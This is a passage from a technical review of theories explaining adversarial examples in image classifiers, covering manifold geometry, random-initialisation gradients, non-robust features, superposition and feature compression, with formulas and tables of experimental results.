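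| ImageNet | 0.19% to 0.27% | 137,000 to 277,000 |

A few dozen clusters is plausible for ten digits in various handwriting styles. Over a thousand perpendicular clusters in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 is hard to believe, and the figure for ImageNet is close to or above the number of dimensions, which is the maximum possible number of perpendicular clusters. These estimates are crude, because subtracting the average image before measuring perturbations against images would lower them, and a deep network could average features that aren't visible as clusters of pixels. Still, averaging over clusters of images seems able to explain the fragility of digit classifiers much better than that of photograph classifiers.

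Feature averaging also doesn't fully explain the effect of image resolution. Enlarging images by copying pixels leaves the number of clusters and the angles between them unchanged, so feature averaging predicts that the same relative perturbation will fool the network at every size. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that ordinary networks became more vulnerable as the images got larger. Something besides averaging must contribute to this vulnerability, such as the steep gradients these networks inherit from their random initial weights.

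## How does data confined to few dimensions leave room for attack?

Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels gives it 196,608 coordinates. All the enlarged images still lie in a subspace of 3,072 dimensions, because the copies of a pixel are always equal. The data never vary in the other 193,536 dimensions, so how a classifier responds to changes in them has no effect on its accuracy, but an attacker can make those changes.

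Natural images may leave most of their space unused in a similar way. Nearly every arrangement of pixels looks like noise, and a common view is that photographs lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full pixel space. An on-manifold perturbation turns one natural-looking image into another. An off-manifold perturbation moves the image in a direction in which natural images don't vary, away from the real examples of every class. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, report that 95% of the variance lies in 216 directions for CIFAR-10 images and 153 for MNIST digits.

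### Tilting a boundary without losing accuracy

Tanay and Griffin showed in 2016 that a boundary can separate two classes well and still pass very close to the data. Suppose an input has two coordinates. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.001. The data therefore lie almost exactly on the horizontal axis. The table compares four linear classifiers.

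| f(x) | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + 10x₂ | 0.1 | practically 0 |
| x₁ + 100x₂ | 0.01 | below 10⁻²² |
| x₁ + 500x₂ | 0.002 | 2.3% |

The first boundary is vertical. The third makes an angle of 0.6° with the horizontal axis, so it runs almost parallel to the data. Without an attack, an error would require a second coordinate ten standard deviations from its mean, but an attacker can cause one by lowering that coordinate by just 0.01.

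If the data don't vary at all in some direction, tilting the decision boundary in that direction by any angle short of 90° changes no classifications. If they vary a little, few classifications change. In Tanay and Griffin's example, Gaussian data have variances of 1 and 10⁻⁶, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the labels but divides the typical distance to the boundary by about six.

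They attribute the tilting of a boundary during training to overfitting. They trained linear support vector machines (SVMs) on MNIST 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps the weights small. With the strongest penalty, the weight vector was 4° from the line joining the class averages, and with the weakest it was 83° away. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. As the penalty weakened further, the training error approached zero, the test error rose and the boundary tilted towards directions of low variance. The perturbations that fooled these overfitted classifiers looked like faint noise, much as they do for deep networks.

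A penalty on the weights helps only if those weights apply to the pixels themselves. Tanay and Griffin also whitened the digits, a standard step that rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, and trained a regularised SVM on the result. Its test error was 1.5%, but a perturbation of order 10⁻¹⁸ could change its classification. Rounding errors had left a tiny variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified it.

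Without whitening, the SVMs never tilted towards the directions in which the digits don't vary at all. Tanay and Griffin argue that a classifier can overfit only in directions where the data vary at least a little. An SVM's weight vector is also a combination of training images, so it has no component in directions without variance. A neural network's weights do have components in those directions, because they start at random values.

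### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with d-dimensional inputs of norm √d and the usual random initialization. Only the hidden layer is trained, using ordinary or stochastic gradient descent. The data lie in a linear subspace P that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused.

A weight vector wⱼ affects the output on a training example xᵢ only through the dot product wⱼ·xᵢ. The gradient of the loss with respect to wⱼ is therefore a number times xᵢ, and each update adds a combination of training inputs to wⱼ. After any number of steps,

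wⱼ = (initial wⱼ) + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

with coefficients that differ from neuron to neuron. Every xᵢ lies in P, so the sum does too. The part of wⱼ perpendicular to P, written ŵⱼ, keeps its random initial value throughout training.

At any input x in P, the part of the input gradient perpendicular to P is

(1/√m) · (the sum of aⱼŵⱼ over the active neurons)

Only the parts of the weights inside P determine which neurons are active, so the vectors ŵⱼ in the sum remain independent and Gaussian regardless of the labels or the length of training. Each vector has length about √(ℓ/d), so if a share α of the neurons is active, the sum has length about √(αℓ/d). The theorem guarantees a length of at least √(αℓ/(2d)) with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). With half the neurons active and 90% of the dimensions unused, the typical length is 0.67, compared with 0.71 for the whole gradient of a random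 network.

This bound holds for any width and any number of training examples. It is consistent with the margin-maximising solutions of the previous section because those describe the limit of endless training, where the learned part of the weights grows until the part left from random initialisation is negligible by comparison. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops much earlier, once the smallest output on the training set reaches about (log d)².

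The theorem could explain the effect of enlarging images. Copying pixels adds unused dimensions. The norm of the gradient along them stays about the same while the norm of the images grows, so the perturbation needed to fool the network shrinks relative to the image. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on enlarged images, and the theorem covers only fully connected ones. The same mechanism could explain why higher resolution made the networks in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* more fragile.

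### How long must the perturbation be?

A steep gradient doesn't prove that a nearby input gets the other label, so Melamed and colleagues also construct a perturbation. It lies along the sum of all the vectors aⱼŵⱼ, which is the unused part of the direction S that works for many inputs of a random network. The direction is the same for every input in P, apart from its sign. With high probability, a perturbation δ in that direction flips the output's sign and has length

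‖δ‖ ≤ 8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/m′) · √(d/ℓ)

where m′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the predicted label. The fewer dimensions the data use, the shorter the perturbation: raising the unused share from 10% to 90% divides the bound by three. If ℓ and m′ are fixed shares of d and m, the relative perturbation is of order |f(x)|/√d.

The constant in the bound is large. With a quarter of the neurons opposing the label and 90% of the dimensions unused, the bound is 48 · |f(x)|. For an output of 1 and d = 3,072, that is 86% of the input's length, while judging by the gradient, about 2.7% would be enough.

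The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which rules out wide networks. Even with 3,000 of 3,072 dimensions unused, the network could have no more than eight hidden neurons. The condition is there because the proof needs the perturbation to move every neuron's input in the right direction. Neuron j's input changes by an amount proportional to ℓ/d from ŵⱼ's own term in the sum, and by a random amount proportional to √(ℓm)/d from the other neurons' terms. The first is reliably larger only if ℓ is well above m. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of their technique. In a wide network, the perturbation doesn't need to move every input in the right direction, because the random amounts should mostly cancel in the output, as they do in networks with random weights.

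Real images lie only roughly in a flat subspace. The 5% of CIFAR-10's variance outside the leading 216 directions corresponds to 22% of an image's typical distance from the average image, so training does change the weights in those directions. But this variance is spread over 2,856 directions, and images vary along a typical one by only about 0.4% of that distance. CIFAR-10 therefore looks more like Tanay and Griffin's data, which has many directions of low variance, than like a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

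### Smaller starting weights and weight penalties

Starting with smaller weights should reduce the steep gradient if the random start causes it. If each initial weight has standard deviation β, the gradient perpendicular to the data is at most β√(2αℓ), again with high probability. With the usual choice, β = 1/√d, this gradient can be of order 1. With β = 1/(d√2), it is at most 1/√d. By the linear estimate, an attacker who stays perpendicular to the data then needs a perturbation about as long as the input.

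Penalizing the squared length of the weights has the same effect, but more slowly. The penalty multiplies ŵⱼ by (1 − ηλ) at every training step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. The data do not counteract this shrinkage, so the random part decays exponentially. If ηλ = 10⁻⁴ and d = 3,072, reaching the same guarantee takes about 44,000 steps.

The first experiments used data simple enough to plot, with seven points on a line in the plane and 25 points on a flat sheet in three dimensions. After ordinary training, the decision boundary passed close to the data in the direction in which the data did not vary. With smaller initial weights or a penalty, the boundary was farther away and, in the stronger versions of the experiment, almost perpendicular to the data. A five-layer network trained on the seven points behaved the same way.

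Melamed and colleagues then trained three-layer networks on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits reduced to their 32 main directions. They divided the first layer's initial weights by increasing factors and attacked 200 points each time. Smaller initial weights made the networks harder to fool when the attacker was confined to the unused directions or could move anywhere, but made almost no difference when the attacker had to stay within the data's subspace. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the data were chosen to suit it. Small initial weights are also one of the conditions under which ReLU networks provably average features, so the remedy can leave a network fragile within the data's subspace.

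### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a broader picture for trained networks. In their simulation, red and blue training points formed a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet halfway up a box. The boundary between the colours lay almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below the red points and rising just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect.

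In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the "clinging" phase, the decision boundary quickly moves close to the data manifold. In the slower "dimpling" phase, it develops shallow bumps that put each training point on the correct side. A steep gradient perpendicular to the manifold makes this easier, because the boundary then needs to bend only slightly between neighbouring points of different classes. An attacker can therefore move an image a short way off the manifold and through the boundary. The perturbation is small, and it doesn't resemble the other class because it doesn't lead towards real images of that class. In this model, adversarial training only makes the dimples deeper.

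For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They then split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The table compares the length of the whole perturbation with that of its on-manifold part. The last column shows how much larger the perturbation had to be when the attacker was restricted to directions along the manifold.

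| Dataset | Manifold dimensions / input dimensions | Whole length ÷ on-manifold length | Same ratio for a random vector | On-manifold attack ÷ unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (two classes) | 128 / 3,072 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet (two classes) | 3,584 / 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

The on-manifold perturbations were recognisable on the smaller images. One opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2, and another turned the grass under an aeroplane blue to make a ship. Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones.

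These measurements are weaker evidence for the picture than they seem, because almost any vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. On the photographs, the adversarial perturbations were about as far off the manifold as random vectors, and on MNIST they were less far off than random vectors. The last column adds little evidence because it should equal the third for a nearly linear function, and it roughly does. The data are therefore consistent with a gradient whose direction is unrelated to the manifold, such as one left over from random weights, and don't show that training favors perpendicular directions.

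The autoencoder also approximates the image manifold only roughly. Its reconstructions missed the original images by an average distance of 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the unrestricted attacks could move an image by at most 0.5 and 2, respectively. On average, the autoencoder's "manifold" was therefore much farther from the original image than the adversarial example was.

Evidence for the two phases comes mainly from data in two and three dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. But Shamir and colleagues note that the distance was already small before training. They also leave open why perturbations transfer between networks.

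The theorem of Melamed and colleagues supports the dimpled manifold model's idea that boundaries lie close to flat data, but it gives a different reason. In the model, training builds the steep perpendicular gradient because it is useful, whereas in the theorem the gradient is present at initialization and training can't remove it. Both may happen in real networks, since a gradient left over from initialization wouldn't by itself explain why training brought the boundary closer in the CIFAR-10 networks of De Palma and colleagues.

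### Errors on the manifold

Some adversarial examples stay on the manifold. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes experiments in which Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) approximated the manifold with a generative network. Ordinary adversarial examples left this manifold, but a search within it found others. Stutz and colleagues regard these on-manifold examples as generalisation errors, which a better classifier would make less often. Because learned manifolds are imperfect, they also used synthetic images from a known generator, and most ordinary adversarial examples left that manifold too.

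Unused dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because networks also make errors on the data manifold, such as those Gilmer and colleagues found on their two spheres.

It is often unclear whether a photograph lies on or off the data manifold. Lenses and image compression leave faint patterns, so a small amount of structured noise may be natural. Defences that assume adversarial examples lie off the manifold have a poor record.

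Adversarial training seems to align the input gradient more closely with the data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that it removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions of low variance. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) later found this closer alignment using manifolds estimated by generative models. The dimpled manifold model also predicts it, because adversarial training deepens the dimples, which lengthens the perpendicular route to the boundary and makes the shortest route run more along the manifold.

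### How many dimensions does a network's "cat" have?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the images that a network accepts instead of the images in the data. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample an image from this set, they start from uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the class's probability while keeping every pixel within its legal range, and stop once the probability passes 0.9.

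They measure the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and in no others score exactly 10. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The two distances become more alike as the dimension rises. With finitely many samples, this measure gives only a lower bound.

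| Network and images | Input dimensions | Participation ratio, network's set | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Undefended ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, a network that matches images with text, each set contains the images whose similarity to a phrase exceeds 0.6. Real photographs typically reach about 0.3 for such phrases, so most of them are outside the sets. The set for a string of random letters had as many dimensions as the set for a meaningful phrase.

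Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set comes close to every possible image, which would explain why a small change can turn any image into any class. They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. More robust networks had sets of lower dimension, and random images were farther from those sets. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still about 25 times that of natural images. Samples from these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios of 80 to 140, included recognisable deer, dogs and horses. ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

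Part of this correlation comes from the sampling method. The starting noise varies equally in all dimensions, so if the threshold is close, each sample stays close to its starting noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and about 131,000 in 150,528, which are nearly the figures for the undefended networks. In the most robust networks, the image moves about 24 units before it reaches the threshold, while the starting noise is only about 16 units from uniform grey, so the patterns that the network adds dominate the measurement. A short distance to the set therefore produces a high measured dimension, even if the dimension has no effect on the distance.

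The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because the natural figure of about 10 dimensions describes photographs of cats, not every image that a person would accept as a cat. People still recognise a cat in a slightly noisy photograph, so strictly speaking the set of images they accept has all 3,072 dimensions. The same is true of the set of images to which any network, robust or not, gives a probability above 0.9, because the probability stays above 0.9 for every image close enough in any direction.

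The paper's causal argument rests on a toy model in which the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid with D of the d dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes the term (d − D)/6, which is zero when D = d. With the sizes the paper uses for CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, roughly ten times the length of a typical adversarial perturbation on CIFAR-10, so the model doesn't explain why the perturbations are so small.

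One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43% even though its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, which is some evidence against the claim that robustness requires a low dimension. Salvatore and colleagues can reply that 43% is far from solving the problem. A test of whether lower dimension causes robustness would need to lower the dimension without adversarial training and check whether robustness improves. None of the 18 networks was explicitly trained to have a lower dimension.

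## Do networks rely on patterns that small changes can reverse?

Some of the directions an attacker uses may carry information that helps a network identify the class, unlike directions in which the data never vary. For example, a faint texture might predict "dog" on ordinary photographs even though a tiny change can replace it with one that predicts "cat". Training for accuracy alone rewards a network for using such patterns. On this view, adversarial examples arise because networks learn them.

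### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The first entry of the input equals the label y (+1 or −1) with probability 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d entries are Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean ηy. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of any one of these d entries matches y 51% of the time. Their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time.

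An attacker who can change every entry by 2η, or 0.06, can give the weak entries the distribution of the other class. Their average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time, while the first entry hardly changes.

By the theorem, a classifier with a clean error rate of μ has a robust accuracy of at most 19μ. A clean accuracy of 96% therefore allows at most 76% robust accuracy, and 99% allows at most 19%. The first entry is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, and the weak entries are nearly always right on those inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the first entry on at most a fifth of these. After the attack, the first entry is right and the weak entries are wrong on about 95% of inputs, which look just like the earlier disagreements. The classifier still follows the first entry on at most a fifth of them, so its robust accuracy is at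 most 19%.

This attack has an l-infinity budget. Its Euclidean length is 2η√d = 6, or 6% of the input's length, and this fraction is again of order 1/√d. But an l2 attacker could reverse the first entry with a change of length 2, so the "reliable" entry is more fragile under an l2 budget. The example works for l2 attacks only if the first entry is larger, such as ±10.

More data would not remove this trade-off, because it is a property of the data distribution. In experiments on images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training examples, but reduced it when there were many.

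### Training on images with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that real photographs contain many predictive but fragile patterns. It defines a feature as any function g of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each input, within the perturbation budget, to make y·g(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

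Their best-known experiment began with an ordinary trained network. For each training image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made the network predict that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network only on these altered images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

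| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible content of its images is misleading. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what people see will call real dogs cats, so the 43.7% score must come from the perturbations.

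In another experiment, they tried to build a training set with only robust features. For each original image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded the same way to both. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

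The hypothesis would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the perturbed images made with one network. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

They worked out the theory for two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance. Suppose the means are ±1 in one direction, with standard deviation 1, and ±0.03 in another, with standard deviation 0.01. The most accurate classifier divides each mean by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 300. It is right 99.9% of the time, but a typical input lies only 0.033 from the boundary. For small attack budgets, adversarial training in effect replaces each variance s² with

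s²/2 + 1/λ + √(s²/λ + s⁴/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the weights become 0.84 and 0.29. The typical distance to the boundary rises to 0.95 and accuracy falls to 84%. In Tanay and Griffin's examples, the boundary tilted towards a direction of low variance that was useless for classification. Here, the direction of low variance is the best predictor available.

### Objections to the experiments

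In an early reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh found that perturbations towards random classes also strengthen robust features slightly, and that a network can get a little test accuracy from this leakage. This objection is weak against the experiment with fixed target classes, because robust features there point to the wrong answer. In another early reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn a good classifier. So some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes.

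*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raised the broader objection that non-robust features taken from a supervised classifier were of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match different views of the same image. These features may therefore be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. The paper also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust images were highly fragile under stronger attacks, which weakens the second experiment considerably.

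*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions whether features divide cleanly into robust and non-robust. It argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the patterns that robust features respond to, so they are more closely related to visible content than the noise-like perturbations suggest.

### Why a wide network can learn from perturbations

The experiment with wrong labels has held up better. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, report that networks trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples have reached 92% accuracy on MNIST and 77% on CIFAR-10. They also prove that wide two-layer ReLU networks can learn this way under lazy training.

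Training moves each neuron by its output weight aⱼ times a signed combination of the examples that activate it. The input gradient multiplies the neuron's weights by aⱼ again. Since aⱼ² is never negative, the contributions of different neurons add up instead of cancelling. With the simplest loss, −y f(x), the perturbation that raises the output at xᵢ is therefore parallel to

(T/n) · [y₁Φ(xᵢ, x₁)x₁ + … + yₙΦ(xᵢ, xₙ)xₙ] + ξ

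Here T is the training time, and Φ is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. The vector ξ has length of order 1, up to logarithmic factors, while the length of the first term can reach order T√d. When it does, a perturbation that looks like noise is mostly a weighted sum of the whole training set.

A second network trained on such perturbations, with random target labels, gives a test input z the same label as the first network if three conditions hold. Define the first network's "vote" at z as the average of yₖΦ(xₖ, z)(xₖ·z) over the training examples. A similar formula gives the second network's vote. Up to logarithmic factors, the conditions are:

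- The first vote has a size above order 1 + 1/T.
- The second has a size above order 1/T + (√d/ε)(1/T′ + 1/√n), where T′ is the second network's training time.
- The two votes have the same sign.

The width m must also exceed order d²(T + T′)². For a CIFAR-10 image, d² is more than nine million, but about 100 neurons were enough in experiments with Gaussian data. Kumano and colleagues prove a similar result for training on the perturbed images themselves.

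The theorem allows any data distribution, whereas earlier theory required perpendicular training examples. But the votes depend on the data, so the networks don't necessarily agree on all data. The paper takes ε to be of order √d, a constant fraction of the input's length, which is much larger than the perturbations that fool classifiers of photographs.

Even so, the result weakens the conclusion that Ilyas and colleagues drew from their experiment. If a perturbation contains a sum of training examples, a new network can learn from it even when the data contain no especially fragile patterns. The new network's success shows that perturbations carry information about the classes, but not that this information made the first network fragile.

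### Fragile parts of kernels and neurons

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split a lazily trained network into separate features. The kernel values between the training examples form an n × n matrix with eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ and eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. Without its random initial function, the fully trained network is a sum of n terms, one for each eigenvector:

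(uᵢ·y / λᵢ) · [uᵢ₁K(x, x₁) + … + uᵢₙK(x, xₙ)]

Here y is the list of training labels. The error along uᵢ decays like exp(−λᵢt/n), so training fits the terms with large eigenvalues first. Terms with small eigenvalues need large coefficients to fit the labels, so they tend to be steep.

Tsilivis and Kempe found that the features with the largest eigenvalues tend to be robust, while those with smaller eigenvalues include some that are useful on clean images but easy to reverse. This agrees with Hou and colleagues' theorem that stopping lazy training early makes a network more robust. It also gives "non-robust feature" an exact meaning, though only for networks that the kernel describes well.

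In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trace fragility to individual neurons. Each input in their model combines a few patterns from a large dictionary. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network leaves "dense mixtures" in the hidden weights, meaning that each neuron has small weights on very many patterns besides the ones it mainly detects.

For example, suppose a neuron has weight 1 on its main pattern and 0.01 or −0.01 on each of 10,000 others, and all the patterns are perpendicular and have length 1. If an input contains the main pattern and 100 of the others, those 100 change the neuron's response by only about 0.1, because their positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. An attacker who adds or subtracts 0.01 of each of the 10,000 other patterns, according to the sign of its weight, can change the response by 1, as much as the main pattern contributes.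 This perturbation has length 1, about 10% of the input's length.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training removes enough of these mixtures to make the network robust. They also prove that linear classifiers and the network's neural tangent kernel cannot resist perturbations of the same size, however they are trained. In their model, lazy training therefore cannot make the network robust.

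### Superposition

A layer of 20 neurons has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. It can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up some of the others. This interference does little harm if few features are present at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a version with 100 features and 20 hidden neurons:

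h = Wx, and the reconstruction is max(0, Wᵀh + b)

If we ignore b and the ReLU, and all 100 features have directions of length 1 spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, an attacker can change the reading of one feature by up to √5 times the length of the perturbation. With perpendicular features, the change would be at most the length of the perturbation. The squared error an attacker can cause in one feature therefore grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

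Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition and adversarial vulnerability each affect the other. They first trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and attacks 10% as long as the average input did more damage. Vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then trained the networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, which reduced superposition for a given rarity of features. In the networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training as with it. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter too.

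*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this to non-robust features. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of rarity tested. The setup nearly guarantees this result, because the attacker's budget was about 1, several times the largest value a weak feature could take.

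The evidence from a real network is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet18. Instead, they compared versions that others had trained against l2 attacks of different strengths. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features in a large learned set. With the same number of active features, the reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as evidence that those networks have less superposition.

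Another possible explanation is that the activity varies in fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. There is also reason to be cautious about sparse autoencoder scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

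Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features in ResNet18's last stage. An attack with many gradient steps raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks exploit interference. FGSM, a one-step attack, raised it only to 128, so a one-step attack apparently doesn't need to activate many extra features.

### Feature compression

Another account attributes adversarial examples to networks using too little of the information that separates the classes. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) proposed an early version, noting that an MNIST classifier reduces 784 pixels to ten numbers. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024), Gao, Lu and colleagues proved theorems based on this idea that compare networks with the best possible classifiers.

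The first theorem concerns d training examples with independent standard Gaussian entries, each in its own class. The examples are nearly perpendicular, like the cluster centres of Frei and colleagues, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest example again withstands perturbations up to about √(d/2), or 71% of the input's length. But if a network outputs exactly 1 for each example's own class and 0 for every other class, then with high probability its answer can be changed by a perturbation no longer than a constant that doesn't depend on the input dimension d or the width m. The network's robustness is therefore only of order 1/√d of the best possible.

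The proof treats the network as linear, so the output for class i is wᵢ·x for some vector wᵢ. This vector must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 examples, which leaves only one possible direction. The output for class i therefore depends only on the part of xᵢ along that direction. The length of this part is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, typically about 0.7, compared with 55 for xᵢ when d = 3,072. Removing this part from xᵢ reduces the output for class i to zero, level with the others.

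The theorem depends heavily on having as many examples as dimensions. With half as many, the shortest weight vectors that fit the examples would put the boundary about 50% of the input's length away. A second theorem avoids this problem with 2ᵈ examples of the form Az, where A is a random Gaussian matrix, every entry of z is +1 or −1, and the label is the last entry of z. A change of constant length can again flip the output of a linear network that fits all of them, although the classes are at least a constant times √d apart. But the optimal classifier used for comparison has to find the nearest of the 2ᵈ examples, and direct search through that many is infeasible for inputs the size of a photograph.

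For nonlinear networks, Gao, Lu and colleagues compare the gradient with the line from an input to the nearest example of another class. If the two directions are unrelated, an attacker's path is about √d times shorter than that line. Their argument resembles Tanay and Griffin's argument about angles, and it assumes the poor alignment instead of deriving it from training.

Gao, Lu and colleagues ran small tests. They trained linear networks with 3,000 hidden neurons on data from the second theorem with d = 12. In 18 accurate runs, the network's robustness relative to the optimal classifier averaged 0.36, against a prediction of 0.33. They also tested five MNIST digits and four photographs of English springer spaniels, altering the photographs until a network classified them as Afghan hounds. The perturbations to the photographs were 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound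 picture, compared with predictions of 3% to 8%. These results support the link between angle and distance, but don't establish compression as the root cause.

In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues similarly conclude that a network's compressibility can make it highly sensitive to changes in a small number of directions, which an attacker can exploit. A network may be easy to compress, for example, because its output depends mostly on a few neurons.

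### Would more neurons help?

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so extra width cannot remove that trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues also attribute adversarial examples to the data, but their experiments compared architectures without isolating width. In the kernel account, fragile features remain at infinite width. Tsilivis and Kempe tested part of this account by computing perturbations from the kernel alone. These perturbations also fooled finite-width networks trained in the lazy regime. The feature compression account also predicts no benefit from width, because a linear network that fits the required outputs computes the same function at any width of at least d. Gao, Lu and colleagues did not vary the width of nonlinear networks to test this prediction.

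The superposition explanation instead predicts that a wider layer should be more robust if the number of features stays the same, because the features have more room. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tests this with small networks whose inputs contain evidence for several classes. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence, and the network must pass all the evidence through a narrow layer. The table gives robust accuracy for perturbations with an l2 norm of at most 0.2.

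| Width of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

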